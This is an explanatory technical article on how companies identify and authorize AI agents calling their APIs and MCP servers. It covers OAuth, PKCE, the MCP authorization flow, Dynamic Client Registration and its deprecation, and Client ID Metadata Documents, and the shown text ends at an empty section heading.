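# Governing Unregistered AI Agents and OAuth Clients on Enterprise APIs, MCP Servers and Agent Gateways

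## What makes an AI agent an unregistered caller?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by alternating between a language model and outside tools. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, the body that writes the Internet's technical standards), describes this loop. The agent gives the model the material it has, the model's output selects a tool, and the agent calls the tool and adds the result to the material. The loop repeats until the task is done. Many of these tools are application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a service takes requests from other programs.

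An unregistered agent is an AI agent that calls a service whose owner has no record of what it is or who is responsible for it. Companies that run APIs have traditionally known their callers, because developers had to open an account, accept the terms and collect credentials before sending the first request. Agents make this less reliable, because an employee can install an assistant and have it reading the billing system within hours, without the knowledge of the people who run that system.

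Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that how to identify agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, then asks why anyone wants to identify them. API owners have fairly practical reasons. Someone has to decide whether to let the caller in and how much to allow it, and when it misbehaves, someone has to know whom to contact and which credential to revoke. Whether the owner can do any of this depends on what the caller presents, and for most modern APIs that means OAuth.

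### Clients, tokens and consent

OAuth is a standard for giving software limited access to a service without giving it a password. Before OAuth, an application that wanted a user's data stored the user's password. It could then do everything the user could, and the only way to shut it out was to change the password, which shut out every other application too. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the working draft meant to replace the 2012 version, separate four roles instead:

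- The resource owner can grant access. Usually this is a person.
- The client is the software that asks for access, here the agent or the application that hosts it.
- The authorization server decides whether the client gets access, and issues access tokens.
- The resource server holds the data or tools and accepts the tokens.

An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that the client presents with each call. It carries a scope, a named permission such as reading invoices.

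The authorization server refers to each client by a client ID. Hardt and colleagues note that this ID "is not a secret" and forbid servers to treat it alone as proof of who is calling. The server normally also holds the client's redirect URI, the address where it sends the result of a user's approval. It must refuse a request whose redirect URI differs from the registered one, though a program listening on the user's own machine may use a different port number. This check helps keep credentials from going to a counterfeit client after the user has approved the real one, but it does not verify the client's identity while the user is deciding.

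A web application can keep a secret or a private key on its own server and use it to authenticate itself, which makes it a confidential client. A desktop program is normally a public client, because anyone with a copy can extract a credential shipped inside it. The authorization server therefore cannot tell the genuine program from another one that sends the same client ID. A coding assistant on an employee's laptop is usually a public client.

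Consent is the step at which the authorization server signs the user in, shows which client wants which permissions, and asks for a yes or no. After a yes, it sends a temporary code back through the browser, and the client trades the code for a token. Another program that intercepted the code could make the trade first. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015), in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, closed this gap with a one-time proof known as PKCE. For each request the client makes up a random string of 43 to 128 characters, the verifier, and at first sends only a hash of it:

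challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

Nobody can feasibly compute the verifier from the challenge. When the client redeems the code, it sends the verifier, and the authorization server recomputes the challenge from it and checks that the result matches the original. Someone who steals the code but not the verifier can't redeem the code.

PKCE checks only that the client finishing an authorization request is the one that started it. An impostor can start its own request under the assistant's client ID, generate its own verifier and pass the check. According to the guide *Proof Key for Code Exchange*, PKCE does not replace client authentication, and a public client that uses it is still a public client.

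### Where MCP and gateways come in

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for calls from AI applications to outside services. Under MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the application the employee runs, called the host, creates a separate client for each server it uses. An MCP server offers data or tools and may run on the same laptop or across the network. In OAuth terms, the MCP client is the client and the MCP server is the resource server.

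The host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs. This is good for privacy, but it also means that an invoice server receives a request for an invoice without the instruction that led to it.

Companies often place an API gateway in front of their services to receive each call, apply checks and limits, forward the call and keep a record. An agent gateway does this for agents' calls to APIs and MCP servers. The July 2026 revision of MCP put the method and the tool's name in the request's headers, so a gateway can route, rate-limit and audit traffic without reading the body, according to Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates*. But gateways often end the caller's encrypted connection and open a new one to the service, and Kasselman and colleagues warn that an identity the agent proved on the original connection then doesn't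 reach the service.

### One call from start to finish

An employee might ask a coding assistant why an invoice total is wrong. The invoices are behind an internal MCP server that the assistant has never contacted.

1. The assistant's MCP client sends its request without a token. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, a walk-through of a similar call, calls this correct behaviour, since the client cannot yet know where tokens come from. The invoice server answers with status 401 ("Unauthorized"). A header in the answer gives the address of a metadata document and, ideally, the scope the call needs, say `invoices:read`.

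2. The client fetches the document, which is the server's protected resource metadata. Jones, Hunt and Parecki, in *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata*, define the format: a `resource` field holds the invoice server's own address, and `authorization_servers` lists the servers that issue tokens for it. If the address in `resource` differs from the one the client called, the client must discard the document, which blocks one route to impersonation. Where the 401 answer gave no address for the document, the client falls back on a fixed path, `/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource`. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) has it try that path first with the invoice server's own path appended and then at the root of the host.

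3. From the list the client picks an authorization server, here the company's own, and fetches a second metadata document with the addresses for approval and for tokens. The issuer name inside must be identical to the one the client started from. A document on an attacker's host that gives an honest server's name as issuer fails this test.

4. The client supplies a client ID. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* allows for three sources: the company assigned the ID in advance, the client publishes its own description at a web address, or the client registers itself on the spot. The remaining steps are the same for all of them.

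5. The client creates its PKCE verifier and challenge, notes which issuer it expects to hear from, and opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the client ID, the challenge, the scope and a `resource` parameter that names the invoice server.

6. The employee signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect URI with the code, and in most cases with its own issuer name, which the client must compare with the one it noted. If they differ, the client stops before it has sent the code to anyone.

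7. The client sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` parameter to the authorization server and gets back an access token. It may also get a refresh token, with which it can obtain further access tokens later on.

8. The client repeats its original request, this time with the token, and it will attach a token to every request that follows. The invoice server checks that the token is valid and that the token's audience, meaning the service for which the authorization server issued it, is the invoice server itself. A perfectly good token for the company wiki fails here. If all is well, the assistant gets its invoice.

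If the assistant then tries to correct the invoice, its read-only token won't allow the change. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification, the server should respond with status 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the employee to approve broader access.

These checks establish less than their number suggests. A common token format has one field for the client ID and another for the user the client acts for, so the invoice server can record that a given employee read the invoice through a given client. But the client ID is unproven because the assistant is a public client. Dissanayaka also points out that OAuth captures consent only once, when the user grants access, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured.

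Real deployments tend to have more links in the chain. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists downstream APIs, databases and outside software services behind the MCP servers, often across organisational boundaries. If the invoice server needs to call the accounting API behind it, the Model Context Protocol specification forbids it from passing along the assistant's token, so it must obtain its own. This is sound security, but the accounting API may then identify only the invoice server as its caller, even if the invoice server could identify the agent.

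### Four callers under one name

Hardt and colleagues use "unregistered client" to mean a client with no registration at the authorization server, and their specification does not cover the use of such clients. Companies apply "unregistered" more loosely, to at least four kinds of caller, and a control that catches one kind can miss the others.

The simplest kind of unregistered caller is one with no credential. MCP makes authorization optional, and a server that does not use it never sends the 401 response that starts the sequence above, so it serves any client that can reach it. The client may still send a name. In Google's sample request for the July 2026 revision, for example, the client identifies itself as "my-app", version "1.0". The client fills in that field itself, so the name can help with debugging but is no evidence of who is calling.

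An agent that uses someone else's credential is a more awkward case. It may use an API key, a fixed string that the service accepts from whoever sends it, or work inside a session where an employee has already signed in. The service finds a record, but that record describes the program the key was issued to, or the employee, rather than the agent. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because the keys carry no identity, are usually long-lived and are hard to replace. Revoking a shared key also cuts off every other program that depends on it.

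Borrowing credentials seems to be common. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* reports a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes API tools. A quarter of the organisations already had agents calling their APIs in production. About three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other API clients, and about four in ten had not worked out how to handle agents' credentials and identity. Respondents were describing their own employers, so the figures are better evidence that the practice is widespread than of its exact rate.

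An agent that registered itself can also be an unregistered caller. The authorization server has an entry for it, with a name and a redirect URI, but no one in the company is responsible for it. Hardt and colleagues observe that even if such a client receives a secret and authenticates with it every time, this shows only that the requests come from the same client instance as before, not who that client is. They also describe consent phishing, an attack that exploits this. The attacker registers a client and sends an employee a link to the company's genuine authorization server. Even a phishing-resistant login gives no protection, because the employee signs in at the right site and only then makes the mistake of approving the attacker's client.

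Whether an outside vendor's agent counts as unregistered depends on whose register is meant. Suppose the vendor registers its agent with, for example, the provider of a company's email and documents, and an employee then connects it to a work account. The provider has a record of the client, but nobody at the company has decided that the agent should have the company's data.

A breach at Vercel, a hosting platform for web applications, showed in April 2026 the risk of giving an outside vendor access. According to Trend Micro, malware infected the vendor, Context.ai, in about February. The attackers then used Context.ai's compromised OAuth tokens for Google Workspace to get into Vercel's internal systems, where they exposed settings belonging to a reportedly limited group of customer projects. A register of clients would give a company in Vercel's position a list of the vendors whose tokens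 it needs to cancel, though it would not have stopped the malware.

### Registered, authenticated, authorized, approved

Registration means the authorization server has an entry for the client. Authentication means the caller has proved it is that client. Authorization means the caller's token permits the request it is making. Approval means someone entitled to decide for the company has agreed to the client's use.

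The coding assistant in the worked call is registered but not authenticated. Its client ID is on file, but any other program on the laptop could send the same one. This is why Hardt and colleagues advise authorization servers to ask the user to approve the same client ID again unless the client can prove its identity.

A client can be authenticated but not authorized. For example, an agent that reconciles payments on a company server might use a private key to authenticate to the authorization server and receive a token for reading invoices. If it then tries to issue a refund, the payment service can identify the agent but refuses the request because the token doesn't cover refunds. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the same distinction for the web at large, where the identity layer now being built for agents will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it.

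Authorization without approval is harder to spot because every technical check succeeds. For example, an employee connects a vendor's note-taking agent to the company's file store. The vendor's client authenticates with its own key, the employee's consent is genuine, and the token has the right audience and scope. OAuth defines the resource owner as whoever can grant access. Here that is the employee, even though the files belong to the employer, so the basic flow doesn't require the employer's approval.

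An approved agent can still be unregistered. For example, a security team may approve a trial of a purchasing agent, and a developer in a hurry may then give the agent an existing integration's API key. When the agent calls the API, the log shows only the integration.

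## How did clients come to register themselves, and why is that being abandoned?

For most of OAuth's history, developers registered each client by hand. They typed the application's name, logo and redirect URIs into a form at the service and received a client ID. Parecki (2026) notes in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* that this gave the service some record of what the client was and who was responsible for it. This manual method, called pre-registration, works when developers know which services their software will call, and companies like Google and Salesforce can require it.

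In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the user chooses the server, often by pasting its address into the client, and the client's developer may never have heard of that server. In a blog post on client registration, the MCP maintainers concluded that registering every client with every authorization server is impossible.

If any of N clients may need any of M authorization servers, registering them all by hand takes N × M registrations. For a thousand clients and a thousand servers, that is a million registrations. At ten minutes each, they would take one person more than eighty years of full-time work, and each new client would add another thousand.

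But M counts authorization servers, and many MCP servers can share one, so pre-registration fails on the open web long before it fails inside a company. A company with 20 approved clients and 100 internal MCP servers behind a single authorization server needs only 20 registrations. If the same 20 clients must also reach 50 outside vendors, each with its own authorization server, the company needs 1,000 more.

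### Registration as an API call

Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) replaces the form with a request that the client can send itself. Richer, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol*, defined it for cases where developers cannot know in advance who will deploy the service. The coding assistant from the invoice example might send this to an authorization server it has never met:

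```
POST /register HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.company.example
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "client_name": "Acme Coding Assistant",
  "logo_uri": "https://acme.example/logo.png",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none",
  "application_type": "native"
}
```

If the server accepts the request, it answers:

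```
HTTP/1.1 201 Created
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "client_id": "s6BhdRkqt3",
  "client_id_issued_at": 1785196800,
  "client_name": "Acme Coding Assistant",
  "logo_uri": "https://acme.example/logo.png",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none",
  "application_type": "native"
}
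```

The value `none` marks the assistant as a public client. A client that asked for a secret would receive one here, with its expiry time. The server has to return everything it registered, because it may substitute its own values for the ones the client requested.

In this exchange, the server generates only the client ID and the time of issue. The client supplies the rest, and the server verifies none of it. Richer and colleagues require servers to treat the client's metadata as self-asserted unless it arrives in a signed statement. This includes the optional `contacts` field, meant for the addresses of the people responsible for the client, and `software_id`, which should be the same for every copy of a program but which an impostor can also copy.

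The redirect URI is a partial exception. The server doesn't check that the client controls the address, but it sends authorization codes only there, so a client gains nothing by registering somebody else's website. The assistant's address, `127.0.0.1`, gives less protection because it means "this computer", and any program running there can listen on it.

DCR does have one advantage for desktop programs. Each copy can register after installation and obtain its own secret instead of sharing one with all the others. If one copy's secret leaks, the other copies are unaffected.

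### Who may register

Parecki published four objections to DCR on 29 July 2026, the day after MCP deprecated it. He has a stake in its replacement, the Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD), a file the client publishes at a web address that doubles as its client ID. The Model Context Protocol proposal to adopt CIMD cites a draft under his name, and his earlier post, *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025), describes his several months of work on MCP's authorization rules. The 2015 DCR specification discusses several of the problems he raises and provides safeguards, so we can check how far each objection holds.

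He begins with the registration endpoint, which in an open ecosystem has to accept requests from anyone, including attackers and bots. An authorization server can restrict it by requiring an initial access token, a credential the client or its developer must already hold in order to register. According to Richer and colleagues, developers commonly get this token through a manual portal at the authorization server, which means each developer has to fill out a form by hand again. The token also need not identify any particular software, since it shows only that its holder may register a client.

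Rate limits are less burdensome. Each open registration writes to the authorization server's database, and a limit keeps an attacker from flooding it. A limit does little against phishing, which needs only one registration. If it counts requests per network address, it may also block an office where hundreds of employees share one address.

Some companies leave the registration endpoint open but require approval before a client can be used. Qlik, a data-analytics service, lets any application that knows a customer's hostname register, but the application can do nothing until one of the customer's administrators makes the first connection and approves it (*OAuth dynamic client registration*). Qlik deletes unapproved clients after 60 minutes. Once an administrator has approved a client, colleagues can connect through it, each giving their own consent.

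This gives the decision back to the company, but it depends on clients reusing their registration. Qlik has observed that Anthropic's Claude and another product, Antigravity, register a new client for every connection, so only an administrator can complete a connection. Qlik tells customers to go back to a manually configured client for both products.

### When to delete a registration

An authorization server that accepts registrations must also decide when to delete them, and Parecki finds no clean rule for this. Deleting clients after some hours without use breaks those that people need only occasionally, and is too late if a malicious client has already acted. Waiting until a client's last refresh token expires is safer, but on a busy server the table of registered clients keeps growing.

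A client has no good way to find out that its registration no longer exists. It sends the user to the authorization server with a client ID the server no longer recognizes, and the user gets stuck on an error page. The server can't safely send the browser back to the client with an explanation, because it no longer has a registered address for the client. If it used whatever address the request contained, attackers could use the server to redirect people to any site. Parecki writes that clients tend to avoid this problem by registering again at every login, which adds still more records.

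Deleting a client's registration can stop an existing user from reconnecting, according to *ChatGPT connector stuck on deleted OAuth client_id*, a post on OpenAI's forum by the developer of a stock-market app for ChatGPT. On 26 May 2026, a routine cleanup at the developer's identity provider, Auth0, removed a client ID that ChatGPT was still using for the developer's own account. Disconnecting the app, removing it, adding it again and switching browsers all failed because ChatGPT kept sending the deleted ID. New users got fresh registrations and had no trouble. This is one developer's diagnosis, but it fits the advice to servers in OpenAI's *Authentication* to keep a registered client valid for as long as a connector uses it.

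OpenAI seems to have changed how ChatGPT registers clients. A developer in the forum thread *OAuth Client ID is no longer optional* quoted earlier OpenAI guidance that ChatGPT registered a new client each time it connected. It now registers once per server connection and reuses that registration. This produces fewer records but makes each one riskier to delete.

*OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Registration Management* (Richer, 2015) describes a companion protocol that gives a client a token and an address for looking up its own registration. The client could use these to check that its ID still exists before sending a user to log in, so Parecki's statement that no standard mechanism exists for this is slightly too strong. But the protocol is experimental and optional, so a client can't count on a server supporting it.

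Richer and colleagues also allow an authorization server to avoid the growing table by encoding the whole registration in the client ID, encrypted if necessary, and keeping no record of its own. A company that does this has no list of clients to inspect, and must keep a separate list of blocked IDs if it wants to block a client.

### Two clients with the same name

Parecki considers impersonation the most serious problem. An attacker can register a second "Acme Coding Assistant" with the same logo and description. The authorization server issues it a different client ID, but the employee asked to approve it sees an identical consent screen. In his view, DCR's design makes such an impostor impossible to detect.

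This goes too far for clients that run on websites. The attacker needs to receive the authorization code at an address they control, so the redirect URI has to differ from the genuine client's. Richer and colleagues suggest that servers compare the logo's domain with the redirect domain and warn users about recently registered clients. A server can also restrict which redirect URIs it accepts. *When MCP Meets OAuth*, a study by the business software security company Obsidian Security, reports that some MCP servers accept only URIs that point to the user's own machine, use the private address scheme of a particular desktop program, or belong to a pre-approved domain.

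Someone has to maintain a domain list, and a new web client has to wait until its domain is added. This brings back some of the manual work of pre-registration, though one entry covers every copy of the client. A new restriction may also miss clients that registered before it. The payments company Square added a restriction to fix a flaw, but Obsidian Security found that older clients could still bypass it.

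Parecki's objection does hold for desktop programs. The genuine assistant and an impostor on the same laptop can use the same local redirect URI, so the address does not distinguish them. DCR's remedy is the software statement, a signed description of the client that overrides the client's own description of itself. Richer and colleagues leave each deployment to decide which signers its authorization server should trust. Because vendors typically ship the same statement with every copy of a program, an impostor can extract it and present it too. Richer and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases a statement alone is not enough to fully identify the software.

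The MCP maintainers have considered a stronger version. The vendor's own backend would sign the user in and then issue a short-lived statement, which the authorization server would check against keys the vendor publishes. An impostor would have to break into the backend or fool its login. But every vendor of a desktop agent would need to run such a service, and every authorization server would need to support it. Parecki objects that defences of this kind remain voluntary, so an authorization server that wants to admit every client cannot require them.

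The maintainers consider identity a separate problem from the choice of registration method, and Parecki himself lists desktop apps among the things CIMD does not solve. Impersonation on a laptop is therefore a good reason to distrust a self-registered client, but it gives little reason to expect much more from CIMD.

### Credentials without end

The last objection is that DCR burdens the client. For each authorization server, the client has to store a client ID and perhaps a secret, replace the secret before it expires, and work out when to register again. None of the safeguards reduces this work. An initial access token is one more credential to obtain, and the companion management protocol adds another token per registration.

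DCR removed the manual labour from N × M registration, but it also multiplied the number of records by the number of installations, because each installation registers separately. The MCP maintainers give the example of someone who uses Claude Desktop on a Windows machine and then on a Mac, which creates two registrations for one application and one person. If a company has 500 employees with two computers each, and they all connect the same assistant to 30 authorization servers, the result is 30,000 registrations. An administrator at any one of those servers would find a thousand entries with the same name.

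Richer and colleagues let a server give all copies of a program the same client ID, for example by matching their software statements. This shortens the list of registered clients, but only for vendors who supply a statement. The server should still not give the copies a common secret.

### How MCP adopted DCR and then dropped it

The Model Context Protocol (2024) launched in November 2024 with no authentication or authorization in its core specification, though its developers were considering how to add them. In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) added its first authorization rules, which strongly recommended, but did not require, that clients and servers support Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). The developers argued that clients cannot know all servers in advance, that manual registration would put users off, and that each server could still set its own policy. In their worked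 example, the MCP server acted as its own authorization server, but the rules also allowed a separate one.

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol made the MCP server a resource server and moved the recommendation to support Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) to the authorization server. This was a better design because companies could use their existing login systems, but most of those systems did not offer DCR. Obsidian Security tested 660 authorization server endpoints and found that 27 of them, or 4%, supported it. Obsidian doesn't explain how it chose the 660, so the result is good evidence that support was rare, though the exact rate is uncertain. It attributes the low support to the risk of spam, phishing and denial-of-service attacks from open registration, and says few organisations wanted to risk a working login system for a new protocol.

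Many vendors got around this with a proxy. Their MCP server offers DCR to clients as if it were an authorization server, but uses a single, manually registered client ID with the vendor's real authorization server. Because all agents share one identity at the real server, it can only cut off all of them or none. Obsidian Security also found several products in which an attacker could have exploited the shared ID to take over accounts.

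Customers also devised their own workarounds. In the forum post *ChatGPT Custom Connector + Auth0 + Entra ID*, a user reports putting Auth0 in front of Microsoft's Entra ID because Entra ID did not support the kind of registration ChatGPT required. The login worked in the first browser the user tried but failed for other employees.

In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards that build on OAuth, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper by South and co-authors. The whitepaper found a "critical security flaw" in the way MCP used DCR, because it created large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer, an organisation or anyone accountable. It rated this a high risk for any enterprise. It also said that DCR made robust identification of clients impossible, which is fair for an endpoint that asks for no evidence, but not for one that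 requires a trusted software statement.

The whitepaper and the MCP maintainers' blog post both thank Parecki for his help, so these critiques are less independent than they look. This makes Qlik's and OpenAI's instructions useful, because both companies still support DCR and have to deal with its failures. Auth0, which sells DCR as a feature, also advises against it for MCP servers in production. Auth0's *Dynamic Client Registration* recommends that administrators register clients manually through CIMD instead.

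The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) replaced DCR with CIMD as the method that clients and authorization servers should support, but still allowed DCR for compatibility with earlier versions. The July 2026 revision deprecated DCR, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). New implementations should not adopt it, and existing ones should migrate. The deprecation applies only to MCP, and other systems built on OAuth can keep using DCR.

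The Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) says DCR can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and the maintainers may decide to wait longer. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), a history of the rules, still listed the July revision as the newest in mid-November 2026. Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably rely on assumptions the specification has since dropped.

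### The rules that apply now

A client that supports every method should try them in this order, under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol:

1. Use a client ID from pre-registration, if it has one for this server.
2. Use CIMD, if the authorization server's metadata advertises support.
3. Use DCR, if the metadata lists a registration endpoint.
4. Ask the user to enter the client's details.

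Pre-registration comes first, even though it cannot cover the open web, because the work of registering the client has already been done. It remains practical for a company with a few dozen approved clients and one authorization server.

The order is a recommendation that clients can depart from. OpenAI, for instance, lets the builder of a ChatGPT plugin choose DCR even where CIMD is available. The company that runs the authorization server has firmer control, because clients cannot register themselves if the server has no working registration endpoint.

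The July revision also tightened the rules for client credentials obtained through pre-registration or DCR. A client must store them under the issuer name of the authorization server that issued them, and must never use them with any other authorization server. Otherwise, if a migration or an attack caused an MCP server to point to a different authorization server, the client might send its secret there.

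Under this rule, when a company changes identity providers, clients that used DCR must register again with the new provider. Clients with pre-registered IDs should show an error and wait for someone to supply new ones. A client that uses CIMD can keep its ID, because the ID is a web address that does not belong to any authorization server.

Switching off the registration endpoint stops new clients from registering themselves but doesn't remove existing ones. Their IDs, and any tokens they hold, keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. An administrator who wants to clear out these clients has the same problem as Auth0's customer, which is distinguishing abandoned records from those an employee's assistant will need again.

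## Can a web address serve as a client's identity?

With a Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD), a vendor publishes one description of its client at a web address, and the client gives every authorization server that address as its client ID. Each server reads the description when needed, so nobody has to register the client first.

The idea of using a web address as a client's identity is older than AI agents. *Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2025), a slide deck for an IETF meeting, gives the example of apps for Mastodon and WordPress. Anyone can host these services, so an app's developer has no central place to register. The rules described here come from draft 03 of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a work in progress dated 2 November 2026.

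### One document for every server

The vendor of the coding assistant from the invoice example could publish this at `https://acme.example/oauth/client.json`:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://acme.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Acme Coding Assistant",
  "client_uri": "https://acme.example",
  "logo_uri": "https://acme.example/logo.png",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1/callback"],
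  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["none"]
}
```

The document uses the same fields as Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), and the vendor still writes every value itself. The difference is that `client_id` must be the document's own address. The thousand company computers that produced 30,000 registrations under DCR would now all present this one ID.

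The address must use `https` and have a path longer than `/`. It can't contain a password or a fragment (the part after a `#`). Servers compare addresses character by character, so adding `:443` creates a different client even though it leads to the same page. If a vendor moves its document to a new address, every server treats it as a new client, and its users may have to consent again.

### From the address to the consent screen

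An authorization server announces support with the field `client_id_metadata_document_supported` in its own metadata. When the assistant then sends its address as the client ID, the server works through these steps:

1. **Recognise the address.** The server checks the format and decides whether to treat the ID as a CIMD address. The prefix `https://` doesn't settle this, because some servers issue IDs of that form for other purposes. The server should also reject an address identical to its own name or that of another server it trusts, since a token about the client could then pass for one about that server.

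2. **Fetch the document.** Only a response with status 200 counts, and the server must not follow redirects. Parecki and Smith recommend that it read no more than 5 kilobytes.

3. **Match the client ID.** The `client_id` in the document must equal both the ID in the request and the address the server fetched. If an attacker copies Acme's document to another site unchanged, this check fails. If the attacker edits the field, the check succeeds, but the client now has an ID on the attacker's site.

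4. **Check the redirect URI.** It must be one of those in the document, though the port may vary for an address on the user's own machine. The client and server must also have at least one grant type and one response type in common.

5. **Apply local policy.** The company may accept only certain domains, or limit what their clients can request. Ping Identity's PingFederate server does this before the fetch, so it needn't contact a domain it would refuse anyway.

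6. **Show the consent screen.** The server should display the hostname of the client ID. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires the hostname of the redirect URI. A server that shows the logo must first download it, check that it is an image and serve its own copy. Otherwise the vendor could change the logo after a review.

7. **Cache the result.** The server follows the document's caching headers but should set its own minimum and maximum. It must not cache errors or malformed documents. The default in allauth's *Client ID Metadata Document*, the guide to a login library for the Django web framework, is one hour. A longer period means fewer fetches, and gives the vendor fewer clues about when people sign in, but changes to the document take longer to arrive.

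After the employee approves, the client exchanges its code for a token as before.

### Keys instead of secrets

Anyone can read the document, so it can't hold a secret. Draft 03 bans client secrets, private keys and every authentication method based on a shared secret. A client that can protect a private key publishes the matching public key, either in the document or at an address given there. When the client requests a token, it signs a short statement with the private key, and the server verifies the signature. ChatGPT supports this method, called `private_key_jwt`, and OpenAI keeps the private key on its own servers.

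If a document names no authentication method, the server must treat the client as a public client. If the document lists `private_key_jwt` and the server supports that method, the server must require the signature. The draft is not quite consistent here, because in its example of a client that lists both `none` and `private_key_jwt`, the server only "may reject" an unsigned request. Requiring the signature is safer, because an impostor will choose `none` if it can.

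A vendor replaces its key by publishing a new one, which servers pick up when their cached copies expire. Parecki considers this an advantage over DCR because the vendor doesn't have to coordinate with each server. But anyone who takes over the vendor's website can also publish a key. Auth0 requires the keys to be on the same host as the document, so that an attacker would at least have to control that host.

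### When the fetch fails

Parecki and Smith distinguish temporary failures, such as a timeout, from final ones, in which the server gets the document but finds it malformed or rejects it.

After a temporary failure, the server should stop the login in progress but keep any valid cached copy and the client's refresh tokens. If Acme's website is down for an hour, employees who are already connected can usually keep working. If a client requests a new token while the server has no usable copy, the server returns status 503, which means the client should try again later.

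A final failure can end existing connections. The server should cancel the client's refresh tokens immediately if the document's `client_id` no longer matches the document's address, and may do so if its own policy now rules the client out. After either kind of failure, the server must not send the browser back to the client and should tell the user what went wrong.

A 404 response, which means the page doesn't exist, fits neither definition well. The server must treat it as an error, but the draft doesn't make clear whether the refresh tokens remain valid. A vendor therefore can't rely on deleting a client's document to retire the client.

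### Choosing clients in advance

A company can avoid having its authorization server fetch documents from unknown clients by having an administrator pre-register the address of each client it allows. The client behaves as it does everywhere else. This was hard under DCR because the client ID didn't exist until an employee ran the program. The server should fetch the document when the administrator adds the address, but doesn't have to fetch it again at each login. Parecki and Smith expect this arrangement to be common in enterprises. Clerk's *Connect OAuth clients with Client ID Metadata Documents* (2026) describes a version in which administrators allow a client by its address and choose its scopes.

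Allowing a whole domain takes less upkeep. FusionAuth, which makes login software, fetches documents only from domains on the customer's list. Each domain has its own scopes, and a client can't widen them. Companies should check what an empty list means, because in the open-source Janssen Server it allows every domain.

Whether to allow exact addresses or a whole domain depends partly on the vendor. ChatGPT uses one stable client ID with authorization servers that meet OpenAI's requirements for returning their issuer name. With other servers, it uses a separate ID for each connector, so a company running one of those servers has to add an address for each connector or allow the whole domain. Exact addresses let a company make finer distinctions, however. For example, Anthropic gives its programming tool Claude Code its own document, so a company could allow the hosted Claude apps but refuse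 Claude Code.

To see how the policies differ, suppose an employee wants to connect Ledgerly, a web-based agent that analyses invoices. Its client ID is `https://ledgerly.example/oauth/client.json`, its redirect URI is on the same domain, and it requests the `invoices:read` and `invoices:write` scopes. The company's authorization server has no record of it.

| Policy for unknown domains | What the server does | Outcome |
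|---|---|---|
| Accept unless blocked | Fetches and checks the document, then shows Ledgerly's name and domain | Accepted. If the employee approves, Ledgerly can read and change invoices. |
| Accept with limits | Also requires a redirect URI on the same domain, shows a warning, and removes `invoices:write` | Restricted. If the employee approves, Ledgerly can only read invoices. |
| Refuse unless listed | Stops before the fetch and shows an error | Refused. The employee has to ask an administrator. |

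Under the second policy, Ledgerly can't gain write access by asking the employee again, because the limit is set in the domain's entry and only an administrator can change it.

An attacker could set up `ledgerly-login.example` with the same name and logo, and the first policy would accept this client as readily as the real one. Parecki concedes that a server with no domain policy is about as exposed to impersonation under CIMD as under DCR, so most of the protection comes from the policy.

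In their slides, Parecki and Smith propose that a server trust a client more as more users approve it. The server would drop its strongest warning after about 10 users had approved the client, show the client's name after about 100 and its logo after about 1,000. This suits a large public service better than a company with 300 employees, where no client could reach the last stage. Even on a public service, an attacker might open a hundred accounts and approve the client from each. A company with a short list of approved products is better off with an allowlist.

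### What control of a domain proves

A successful fetch shows that the description came from someone able to publish at that address. If the redirect URI is on the same domain, the authorization code also goes there, so an outsider who uses the client ID can't collect the code. A signature that verifies against the published key also ties the token request to the vendor. The company then has a stable name it can allow, limit or block.

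A web address used as a client ID doesn't show who owns the domain or whether the software is safe. It also doesn't distinguish one agent from another, because the ID belongs to the product. If two employees run agents in the same product, both agents have the same client ID. FusionAuth says its own feature registers a vendor's assistant, not each user's agent session.

Someone can also control an address without controlling its domain. Some websites let customers publish files under the site's own hostname, so an attacker could publish a client document there and the consent screen would show a reputable hostname. Draft 03 allows the redirect URI to be on a different domain, for compatibility with an earlier system, so the authorization code could go to the attacker's site. A server can prevent this by requiring the client document and the redirect URI to share a host. But applying that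 rule to every client would shut out desktop programs, which receive their codes on the user's own machine.

### Programs that listen on localhost

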